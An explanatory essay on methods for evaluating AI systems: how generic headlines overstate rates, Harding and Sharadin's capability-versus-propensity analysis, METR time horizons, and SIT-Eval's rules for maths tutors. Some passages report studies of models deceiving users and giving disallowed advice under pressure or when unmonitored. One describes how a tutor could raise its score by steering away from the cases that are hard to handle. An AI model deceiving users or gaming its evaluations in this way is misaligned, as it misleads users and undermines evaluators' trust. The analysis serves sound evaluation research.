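In 2010 the psychologists Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman compared how much evidence people need to accept a generic with how much they infer from one. In their first experiment, which Cella and colleagues describe, some participants read a generic about an invented animal, such as "lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Their estimates averaged about 95%. Other participants were told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers and judged whether the generic was true. The percentages at which they accepted it averaged about 70%, and they sometimes accepted it at 10% or 30%. Sentences with "most" showed no such gap.

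The 70% is an average of the levels at which participants answered "true", not the minimum they require. A participant who answered "true" at all five levels would score 50%, despite needing only 10%. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal argue in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that this averaging also hid a gap for "most". When they asked people directly for the minimum percentage that would make each sentence true, they found gaps of around ten percentage points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". For generics, the gap was statistically significant for dangerous properties (104 participants) but not for harmless ones (114 participants).

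So the gap is not unique to generics, and its size depends on the question. Someone who names a high minimum when asked for one might still agree that lorches have purple feathers after hearing that 30% do. A tester who has measured a rate and is looking for a headline is more like Cimpian's participants. Cella and colleagues also found the gap in four preregistered studies with 665 people, using a method close to Cimpian's. It was as large for groups of people as for animals.

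Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman propose that a generic has an unstated threshold, which listeners assume to be high unless they have reason to expect a lower one. A speaker uses the generic if it would bring the listener's estimate of how common the property is closer to the truth. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" does this for someone who assumed that almost no insects carry it. Van Rooij and Schulz suggest instead that people mistake a representative property for a common one. This predicts higher estimates for dangerous properties, whereas Tessler and Goodman's explanation predicts lower ones. Cella and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which dangerous properties led people to generalise less, which favours Tessler and Goodman's explanation.

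### "Models deceive users"

Suppose a tester finds that three of ten AI models gave deceptive answers, each in three of ten scenarios, and in three of ten runs of those scenarios. Deception occurred in 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of all runs, yet "models deceive users" could easily pass as a summary. That sentence generalises over models, situations and runs at once, and a reader who took each share to be 95% would expect deception in 86% of runs. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, similarly call "birds fly" doubly generic because it generalises over both birds and events.

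Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related complaint about research that describes AI failures in human terms such as deception. They focus on weak evidence, which matters more when a headline encourages readers to think a finding is nearly universal. Many studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely, use about 50 queries, and some use fewer than ten. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same outputs with different judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

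They also trained a small Llama model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. This background rate matters because "Training on harmful data makes models misaligned" is a causal generic. If harmful data produced a rate of 10% in the same set-up, van Rooij and Schulz's formula would attribute only (0.10 − 0.059)/(1 − 0.059), or about 4%, to the harmful content.

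A verb like "deceive" also implies a motive. Gupta and colleagues argue that results often interpreted as strategic deception may show only behaviour that looks deceptive, which role-play could explain. "Three of the ten models gave misleading answers, in 2.7% of all runs" is a clumsier headline, but it gives the rate and doesn't imply a motive.

### How language models read generics

Language models often serve as judges, so a company that puts a generic into a grading rubric needs to know how they interpret it. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) found that models broadly resemble people in how "all", "some" and bare generics affect what they infer about new cases. Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, all older than today's best, on 20 patterns of reasoning like the one about Tweety. Several did well, but most either treated generics as universal statements or failed to distinguish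 provisional conclusions from strictly logical ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 percentage points among models that had scored above 75% without it.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, compared twelve models, including some from 2026, with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

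A is acceptability from −3 to 3, P is how common the property is within the kind, from 0 to 100, and C is how strongly the property points to that kind, from −3 to 3. Raising C from 0 to 2.5 adds about 2.8 points to A when P is 5, enough to turn rejection into acceptance, but only 0.65 points when P is 90. The models combined P and C in much the same way, though less clearly. On Leslie's account, people find generics more acceptable when the property is striking, but the models did not, even though they recognised which properties were striking. Their ratings depended most on whether they judged the sentence to be factually accurate.

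Models may also overrate scientific claims worded as generics. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated such claims as more credible and impactful than laypeople did, while psychologists rated them lower than laypeople did on both measures.

These experiments suggest that two judges could apply the same rubric differently, though they tested short statements and inferences rather than the grading of transcripts. If an agent refuses nine of ten improper refund requests and grants the other, a judge that takes "the agent declines" to mean that it always declines will fail it, while a judge that allows exceptions may pass it. The company can avoid this by asking the judge only whether each reply is a refusal, and having an ordinary program count the refusals and compare the total with a stated pass mark.

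## Doing arithmetic: what a system would do if it tried

"The model can add two-digit numbers" leaves a tester with the same gaps as "the agent declines". It doesn't specify how many sums the model has to get right, how the tester should phrase them, or whether every correct answer counts. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, fill these gaps by treating "can" as a hidden conditional. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

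### From "can" to "would"

The analysis starts from a claim of the form "M is able to φ", where M is a model and φ (phi) is an activity such as adding two-digit numbers. The tester first decides what counts as doing φ, a choice that Harding and Sharadin call an operationalisation. It consists of queries, which are occasions for showing the ability, and a success condition for each. For addition, a query might be the pair of numbers 23 and 34, with the answer 57 as its success condition. A poor choice weakens the evidence. If we want to know whether someone can tell Ming vases from forgeries but test them on Yuan vases, their score helps us only if the two kinds of vase are similar enough.

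A language model can't process a bare pair of numbers, so someone has to turn the pair into a prompt, such as "What is 23 + 34?" Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (pieces of text) and scores each possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the prompt's wording, the method of picking a token from the scores, and any filters or tools. But if something stays the same in every evaluation, a tester may as well treat it as part of the model. A company that always gives its agent a calculator can therefore test the two together, as long as it doesn't credit the result to the model alone.

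The crudest test would give a model one sum under one set of conditions, but the model might pass by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random whatever the input. It will occasionally print the correct sum, but it can't add. A model might also fail because of a bad prompt, as a person who can add might fail in a badly lit room. Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners already allow for both problems by crediting a model with an ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions.

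This still allows coincidences. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding the numbers. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of logical inference by relying on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

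Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition about trying. M can φ if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds from query to query when aiming at φ is the best explanation of its output.

This definition combines an existential reading of background conditions, where one good prompt is enough, with a threshold reading of queries, where the model has to succeed on many different sums with that prompt. Harding and Sharadin set no number for "reliably" and let it depend on the capability, since for something like hate speech even one situation may be a concern. The definition also doesn't distinguish new sums from repeats of the same sum, so systems A and B, which both averaged 90%, could both count as reliable.

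### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin propose a test for whether a model is trying to add, in a sense of "trying" that doesn't imply intentions. The test changes the input in two ways. If we replace 23 with 24, a model that is adding should give a different answer. If we instead reword the original question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34", it should give its original answer. An output that passes both checks counts as an attempt to add, even if it is wrong. The prompt that dictates 57 fails the first check. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because the answer may change when we reword the question.

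The full procedure is to generate many sums, run them under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and calculate the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model attempts 40 sums out of 100 and gets 38 of them right, and for the other 60 it replies that it doesn't do homework. Its overall success rate is 38%, but its success rate when it tries is 95%. If we count only successes that come from attempts, then

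P(success) = P(tries) × P(success | tries),

or 0.38 = 0.40 × 0.95. The second factor measures capability, and the first measures a propensity, which an overall score conceals.

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain the effects of some kinds of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people prefer, makes it much less likely to attempt hate speech. They argue that the model mostly remains able to produce hate speech when it does try, because suitable prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. Including solved examples in a prompt helps to get a model to attempt the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it does.

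The test for trying has a weakness when outputs are random. Suppose a model adds correctly nine times out of ten and otherwise prints a random wrong number. If we reword the question after a wrong answer, the answer will almost certainly change. The wrong answer then fails the second check and isn't counted as an attempt, so the model scores close to 100%. A consistent mistake, such as never carrying the one, would still be counted. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, and a tester could avoid this problem by judging attempts from the pattern over many runs.

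A model that never tries is harder to deal with. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would want to say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment to the definition, which requires that some action practically available to the model would typically lead to success. For a text model, they measure availability by the probability of the relevant outputs. This improves the definition, but a tester who has discarded every output because none was an attempt still has nothing to score.

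### Comparing two models fairly

Giving two models the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the prompt may suit one model better than the other. Suppose model X gets 80% of sums right when we ask only for the answer, and 97% when we ask it to write out each step. Model Y gets 90% and 92%. Y is ahead when we ask only for the answer, but X is ahead when each model gets the prompt that suits it best. Harding and Sharadin argue that comparing models on their best prompts is the fair test of capability. The condition that the model is trying to add rules out prompts that contain the answer, because the model would then copy the answer instead of adding.

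Luck also affects which prompt scores best, so if a tester tries 20 prompts on 50 sums each, the highest score will probably be a little too high. A tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of sums and scoring the model on another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does this with software tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff adjust each agent's set-up on a small development set and then measure performance on a separate, larger one.

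Y is the better choice for a company whose customers will only ever type the simple question, even though X is better at addition. Harding and Sharadin allow for this with a narrower, "deployment-specific" ability, which is assessed by holding fixed whatever users can't change. A model behind a perfect content filter would lack the deployment-specific ability to produce hate speech but keep the general one, much as a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile.

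### A curve instead of a verdict

Harding and Sharadin's procedure ends with a yes or a no, although some sums are much harder than others. Voudouris and colleagues make the difficulty part of what they measure. They write a disposition as a function

p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour, π (pi) describes the context and θ (theta) stands for the properties of the system. The tester holds the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. This is the response rate p(s), with each situation s described by features that someone can measure. If the features are demands, which make the task harder or easier, the curve describes a capability. If they are incentives, which make the behaviour more or less attractive, it describes a propensity.

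The arithmetic example is a test design without data. The behaviour is giving the correct final answer to a multi-step problem, and the context has three features: number of steps, number of digits and complexity of the carrying. The tester has to measure these features before giving the system the problems, then sample many combinations and repeat each one. The result is a curve or surface showing the probability of success, which might drop suddenly at a certain number of steps or decline gradually as the numbers get longer. A tester who needs one number could report the largest number of steps at which success remains highly probable.

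Voudouris and colleagues compare averaging benchmark results to measuring temperature without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, into a cup of tea. Five react, so the person reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher score, but so would the same tea with more sensitive indicators. Similarly, a model's score on a mathematics benchmark depends on which problems the benchmark contains.

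We can see the problem with two invented systems, C and D, which add pairs of numbers of five different lengths.

| Digits in each number | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 98% | 70% |
| 8 | 50% | 65% |
| 10 | 2% | 60% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

If the test had stopped at six digits, C would have averaged 99% and D 75%. If it had contained only the two longest lengths, C would have averaged 26% and D 62.5%. We can predict these results from the curves but not from the shared average of 70%.

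Even with the curves, the choice of threshold affects the ranking. At 80% success, C can handle numbers of about seven digits and D only two. At 50%, C can handle eight, while D could handle about 14 if its success rate kept falling by 2.5 percentage points per digit. C is therefore better for someone who needs dependable answers to short sums, and D for someone who can check the answers and wants occasional help with long ones.

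A popular alternative to averages is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The simplest version gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of success at e^(θ−b)/(1 + e^(θ−b)). Researchers usually estimate both numbers from the same table of successes and failures. Voudouris and colleagues object that a high b then means only that many systems failed the question. We can't learn from b what made the question hard or how to write another one like it, and b can change when someone adds new systems to the table. They don't object to the method when a theory of difficulty supports it. The number of digits in an arithmetic problem, for example, is a measure of difficulty that stays the same whichever systems take the test.

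### Measuring what a system is inclined to do

For propensities, Voudouris and colleagues sketch a test of "giving honest answers" under pressure. The tester varies how well the user justifies a request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether someone seems to be monitoring the conversation. But they define the behaviour as giving disallowed procedural advice. A model can be honest while explaining a forbidden procedure accurately, or dishonest while refusing with a false excuse. The resulting curve would therefore show a propensity to give disallowed advice, and a test of honesty would need a different v.

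The example does illustrate their objection to judging a propensity by the worst behaviour that a tester provoked. Suppose one system gives disallowed advice in 1% of runs under no pressure, 1% under mild pressure and 60% under extreme pressure, while another does so in 30%, 45% and 60%. A tester who reports only the worst result gives both systems the same score, though ordinary users would see very different behaviour. The worst result is still useful to someone who expects determined attackers, but it is the rate at only one level of pressure, chosen because the rate there is highest.

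Researchers have begun to vary incentives more systematically. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) prompts models towards seven levels of a tendency, from −3 to +3, and measures the result. A high correlation between the prompted and measured levels means the model is easy to steer, and its behaviour without such a prompt shows its default. The study also trains classifiers to predict which questions a model will answer correctly. Some use only the demands of each question and others add the model's propensities, so comparing them shows whether propensities help explain success. Propensities could plausibly matter in one task, where the model has to say when a question is unanswerable, because a model inclined to take risks may guess.

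AISI's *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that strategic and non-strategic features of the environment influenced behaviour about equally, so researchers who vary only the incentives that a theory of misbehaviour predicts will matter may miss other influences. A good check on any curve they fit is whether it predicts behaviour in environments they did not use to fit it.

Some behaviour is too dangerous to test directly. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks that share the relevant features with dangerous ones and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They acknowledge that finding these shared features is the main scientific challenge.

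### METR's time horizon

The best-known threshold on a capability curve is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

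Leaving out details of the fitting, the curve is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h/4^(1/β). For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These imply a β of about 0.81. If we extend the same curve, the horizon is about four minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

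The two published horizons are linked because both come from a curve with only two adjustable numbers. METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at hard tasks. Suppose this improvement raised h from 137 to 200 minutes but flattened the curve, lowering β from 0.81 to 0.6. The 80% horizon would drop from 25 to about 20 minutes, even if the model had become no worse at short tasks.

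A 50% horizon of two hours also describes an agent's average success across tasks of about that length, not its chance of success on each one. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR includes. METR (2026) acknowledged this when it enlarged its collection in January, stressing the need to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

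Newer models have reached the limits of that collection. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this collection. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting that capabilities had become harder to measure.

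*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The title doesn't include a success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon would be about seven hours. A title based on the 80% horizon would read "a day's worth of human work". At the current doubling time, the difference between the two horizons is about nine months of progress.

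Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a higher 80% figure of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. This figure is reconstructed from ECI scores, which combine many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR. Naam's main point is that the horizons for real work are much shorter. He calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's own 80% horizon for work inside the company and 177 times Google's, which makes those horizons about 12 and 9 minutes.

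Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. A high threshold is therefore very sensitive to bad tasks. But METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier ones, so impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

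The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

### Which features of the context matter?

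The main difficulty for Voudouris and colleagues is that nobody has a mature theory of what belongs in π. We don't know which features make mathematics hard for language models or which cues make them more likely to deceive. A tester who varies the wrong features may get a flat curve and wrongly conclude that the behaviour is stable.

They reply that finding the right features is the scientific work their framework calls for. People built useful thermometers while they still held false theories of heat, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. We could do the same with arithmetic. In 1111111111 + 2222222222, each number has ten digits and no column carries, while in 587 + 675, each number has three digits and every column carries. If length makes addition hard for a model, it should do worse on the first kind of sum, and if carrying does, it should do worse on the second.

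Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, made a correction of this kind to METR's chart. He reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time is a reasonable first guess at how hard a task is, and Fithian's curve shows where that guess needs revising.

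The reply is less reassuring for dangerous behaviour. Fithian could correct the scale because the systems had attempted tasks of every length. A tester who extrapolates from harmless requests to ones too dangerous to test will have no results that could reveal a missing feature.

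## Rules for a maths tutor: when the condition applies and how to score it

A tester can check a model's arithmetic by giving it an arithmetic prompt, but a conversation may never reach the situation the tester wants to check. For example, nobody can check how a tutor treats upset students until a student gets upset. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty in a test of AI maths tutors, using rules of the form "if situation S occurs, the agent must satisfy criterion C".

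The design assumes that the rules clearly define what counts as following or breaking them, and that the student's messages and the context show which situation has occurred. It also assumes that the tutor either follows a rule or breaks it, and that the conversation contains everything a judge needs to decide which. This last assumption excludes a rule like "make sure the user feels supported", because only the user could confirm it.

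### Twelve rules and nine student actions

The rules describe Socratic tutoring, in which the tutor leads the student to the answer by asking questions. A language model plays the student and is told at each turn to perform one of nine actions. Each action triggers some of the 12 rules. A sample dialogue shows which rules seven of the actions trigger.

| Student's action | What the tutor must do (rule number) |
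|---|---|
| Goes off topic | Reveal no new information (1), ask one leading question (2), stay on the problem (6) |
| Replies ambiguously | Reveal no new information (1), ask one leading question (2), ask what the student means (4) |
| Expresses emotion | Reveal no new information (1), ask one leading question (2), acknowledge the emotion (7) |
| Gets a step right | Reveal no new information (1), ask one leading question (2), encourage (8), confirm the step (10) |
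| Gets a step wrong | Reveal no new information (1), ask one leading question (2), encourage (8), point out the error (9) |
| Is stuck | Ask one leading question (2), reveal information in portions (3) |
| Solves the problem | Accept the answer without questioning it (11), summarise the solution (12) |

The other two actions are nudging the tutor and being confused about something specific. Rule 5, which tells the tutor to explain or adapt, isn't in the table, so it must belong to one or both of these actions.

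The mapping settles some conflicts between rules in advance. A tutor who isn't allowed to reveal anything new can hardly give a hint, so when the student is stuck, rule 3 applies instead of rule 1.

In the sample dialogue, Gerald and Julia share $100 in the ratio 3:2, Gerald spends $10, and the student must work out how much he has left. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the tutor, passed 25 of 29 rule checks. When the student wrote "I don't understand", the tutor asked two questions at once and never asked what was unclear, which broke rules 2 and 4. When the student gave the correct final answer, $50, the tutor asked to see an earlier step, which broke rules 11 and 12.

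The failure on rule 4 casts some doubt on the assumption that the tutor can always see which situation applies. "I don't understand" counted as an ambiguous reply, so the tutor had to ask what the student meant. Later the student wrote "I'm stuck", which counted as being stuck, and the tutor passed by giving a hint. A tutor who sees only the messages could reasonably treat both the same way.

### How eight models did

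Mussabayev and colleagues tested the tutors on 100 school word problems. Every action was equally likely at each turn, and all tutors faced the same planned sequence of actions on a given problem. Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge. The researchers report that the benchmark has 1,292 conversation turns, but they give the same number for a separate set of turns that human experts checked, and one of GPT-5's runs had 650 turns.

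The table shows how often each model followed each rule, in per cent. The first three models are specialised for mathematics or tutoring, and the other five are general-purpose models with a short tutoring prompt. All eight date from 2025 or earlier.

| Rule | Qwen Math | SocraticLM | Llemma | Llama 3.3 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reveal nothing new | 20 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 59 | 49 | 79 | 43 |
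| 2. One leading question | 2 | 77 | 54 | 77 | 74 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| 3. Reveal in portions | 14 | 60 | 21 | 65 | 76 | 72 | 74 | 51 |
| 4. Clarify ambiguity | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| 5. Explain or adapt | 25 | 85 | 30 | 86 | 92 | 98 | 90 | 73 |
| 6. Stay on the problem | 14 | 67 | 40 | 67 | 76 | 77 | 53 | 41 |
| 7. Acknowledge emotion | 25 | 84 | 42 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 84 |
| 8. Encourage | 27 | 93 | 55 | 89 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
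| 9. Point out errors | 0 | 74 | 3 | 57 | 76 | 75 | 60 | 28 |
| 10. Confirm right steps | 40 | 92 | 21 | 64 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| 11. Accept the answer | 20 | 63 | 35 | 65 | 66 | 80 | 40 | 52 |
| 12. Summarise | 10 | 27 | 12 | 39 | 61 | 67 | 29 | 32 |
| Overall | 17 | 64 | 29 | 61 | 73 | 75 | 65 | 55 |

Each rule states what the tutor *must* do, which suggests that the tutor should follow it every time it applies, but the scores are averages. These averages also hide large differences on individual rules. SocraticLM and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same overall, at 64% and 65%. But Gemini withheld new information on 79% of the relevant turns and SocraticLM on only 44%, while SocraticLM was much better at accepting a correct final answer.

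None of the models followed rule 4 more than 11% of the time. This may be partly because the short prompt doesn't mention ambiguity. It tells the tutor to ask one question per turn, bring a straying student back and not reveal steps directly.

With a fuller prompt that included all 12 rules, the overall rate rose from 73% to 82% for Sonnet, from 65% to 73% for Gemini, from 61% to 67% for Llama and from 55% to 60% for the general-purpose Qwen. On rule 4, Sonnet rose from 2% to 47% and Gemini from 9% to 31%, but Qwen stayed at 2%. Sonnet's 47% was above its average of 38% on that rule over five repeats. Some rates fell. For example, Gemini accepted correct final answers 33% of the time, down from 40%.

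GPT-5 dropped from 75% to 62% (the paper's text gives 52%), mainly because 265 of its 650 replies were empty. An empty reply reveals nothing, so it follows rule 1 if the rule is read literally. GPT-5's rate on that rule rose from 49% to 70%, but the empty replies may not be the reason, because the rate also rose for Sonnet, Gemini and Llama.

The short prompt shows what a tutor tends to do with little guidance, and the full prompt shows how well it follows the rules when they are included. The second result is the relevant one for a school that plans to put the rules in the prompt.

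### When the condition never arises

Under the plain "if" of formal logic, a tutor satisfies the rule "if the student makes a mistake, the tutor must point it out" in any dialogue where the student makes no mistake. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true. In the same way, an iron pot that nobody puts under stress satisfies "if the pot is put under stress, it breaks", and so counts as fragile. A tester can score a dialogue with no mistakes as a pass, score it as a failure, or exclude it.

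The choice matters even in a small test. Suppose three tutors each hold ten dialogues, and the student makes at most one mistake in each. Tutor E lets students do the work, so they often make mistakes. Tutor F does most of the work itself, so students have little chance to make any. Tutor G explains so well that students rarely make mistakes.

| | Tutor E | Tutor F | Tutor G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a mistake | 8 | 2 | 2 |
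| Mistakes the tutor pointed out | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Score if the other dialogues pass | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Score if the other dialogues fail | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Score if we exclude them | 75% | 50% | 100% |

If dialogues without a mistake pass, F beats E despite missing half of its students' mistakes, and would tie with E even if it had missed both. If those dialogues fail, G scores far below E because its students made few mistakes, although it never missed one. Excluding dialogues without a mistake gives the share of mistakes that each tutor pointed out, which is what the rule is about. The tester should still report the counts, because "two out of two" is much weaker evidence than "100%" suggests.

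Excluding dialogues doesn't stop a tutor from raising its score by avoiding hard cases. Suppose five of the eight mistakes in E's dialogues were obvious and E caught them all, while the other three were subtle and E caught one. If E stopped asking the questions that lead to subtle mistakes, its score would rise from 75% to 100%, although it would be no better at spotting them. A system trained on this score could learn to avoid those questions.

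The best protection is for the tester to control which situations arise. In SIT-Eval, the simulated student must perform the planned action even if the tutor has just asked about something else. If the student fails to perform it, the judge gives no verdict on the tutor and the turn isn't counted. In the guide for adapting the method to customer service, a simulated customer demands a $500 refund and threatens to call a lawyer, which triggers a rule that the agent must offer to bring in a supervisor. Ryu, Kim and colleagues make the same case for social agents in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*. Testers who only watch an agent may never see how it handles conflict, because no disagreement arises.

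Control is never complete, because a tutor can still affect how long a dialogue lasts. Qwen Math, for example, failed on 55 of the 100 problems after producing so much gibberish that the conversation exceeded the model's input limit. It therefore helps to publish the number of triggered turns next to each rate, since two tutors' rates may not be comparable if one has far fewer triggered turns than the other.

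### "Not applicable" in current tools

Many grading tools give the judge no way to record that a condition didn't arise. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for writing rubrics automatically, uses a judge that must answer PASS or FAIL. Under its prompt, the judge must apply conditions as written, which suggests a pass when the condition is false, but must also fail an answer when required content is missing. If a rule requires the tutor to comfort an upset student, the judge could therefore defend either verdict on a reply that offers a cheerful student no comfort.

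Penalties for flaws have a similar effect to a free pass. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, includes negative criteria, which deduct points only if an answer contains a particular flaw. This is reasonable for a flaw that any answer could have. But if the flaw is "fails to correct the student's mistake", a tutor whose student made no mistake keeps the points.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the judge a third verdict, "cannot assess". By default, the software leaves out any criterion with that verdict and divides by the total weight of the rest. Users can instead give the criterion no credit, give it partial credit or count it as a failure. If the software leaves out every criterion, the score is zero, so a reply that triggers none of the criteria is treated as a complete failure.

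The verdict is mainly for missing evidence, such as an attachment that didn't arrive. The prompt includes an instruction to use it rarely, but no specific guidance for a condition that is plainly false. Judges can also misuse the option. In a test on 100 chatbot conversations, one criterion had an explicit "not applicable" label. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it 16 times, but only six of those choices matched the reference labels, which used it nine times. The other ten removed the criterion from conversations where it should have counted.

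*PReMISE* (2026) separates deciding whether a criterion applies from scoring it. Before any scoring, one judge reads the user's prompt and decides whether a response could succeed or fail on the criterion. Because this decision depends only on the prompt, a model can't avoid a criterion by how it words its reply. This protection is weaker in a long conversation, because the tutor's earlier replies influence what the student writes next.

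### Common and rare situations

Once we know how often a tutor fails in each situation, we have to decide how much each situation counts. Suppose one situation makes up 99% of turns and the tutor fails in 1% of them, while another makes up the remaining 1% and the tutor fails in half of them.

- Equal weights: (1% + 50%) / 2 = 25.5% failure
- Natural weights: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49% failure

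The 1.49% is the share of all turns that will go wrong in use, or 14,900 failures in a million turns. The 25.5% is the tutor's failure rate if both kinds of situation count equally. This is more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but as a forecast of everyday failures it would be 17 times too high. For a student in the rare situation, the tutor has a 50% chance of failing, which neither figure shows. That situation produces 5,000 of the 14,900 failures.

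Mussabayev and colleagues chose equal sampling because natural dialogues contain too few rare situations. In the example, 1,000 natural test turns would include about ten rare ones, and the standard error of the failure rate on those would be about 16 percentage points. With 500 turns of each kind, it would be about two points. A tester who samples equally can still apply natural weights in the final score, provided someone knows how often each situation occurs in use.

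Equal sampling makes the simulated student jump from panic to the weather to a correct answer, and Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked whether such dialogues are realistic. A tutor's failure rate with a distracted student could differ in a conversation that drifts off topic naturally.

"Equal weights" is also ambiguous. The overall scores in SIT-Eval match a plain average of the 12 rule rates, so each rule counts equally, however many turns trigger it. Averaging over the nine student actions instead reverses one comparison. GPT-5 with the short prompt scores 75% by rules and 73% by actions, while Gemini with the full prompt scores 73% by rules and 77% by actions. Gemini does very badly when the student solves the problem. Two of the 12 rules apply only to that action, so it makes up a sixth of the rule average but only a ninth of the action average.

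### A judge that is too strict

To check the judge's verdicts, Mussabayev and colleagues generated 500 dialogues in which the tutor deliberately followed or broke particular rules, in equal proportions. Three experts reviewed 100 of these dialogues and found problems in 0.85% of the items. The judge agreed with the known answers on 2,655 of 3,145 checks, or 84.4%.

It was too strict 2.36 times as often as it was too lenient. In about 344 of its 490 errors it failed a tutor that had followed the rule, and in about 146 it passed one that had broken it. Its accuracy also varied by rule, from 100% on acknowledging emotion to 77% on revealing nothing new and 72% on explaining or adapting. The guide for other fields recommends at least 80% on every rule, and three of the 12 fell short.

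A tester can correct a score for such errors with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of rule-following replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of rule-breaking replies that it fails. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the judge's passes come from two groups, the good replies it recognises and the bad ones it lets through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

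Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is also used for medical screening tests.

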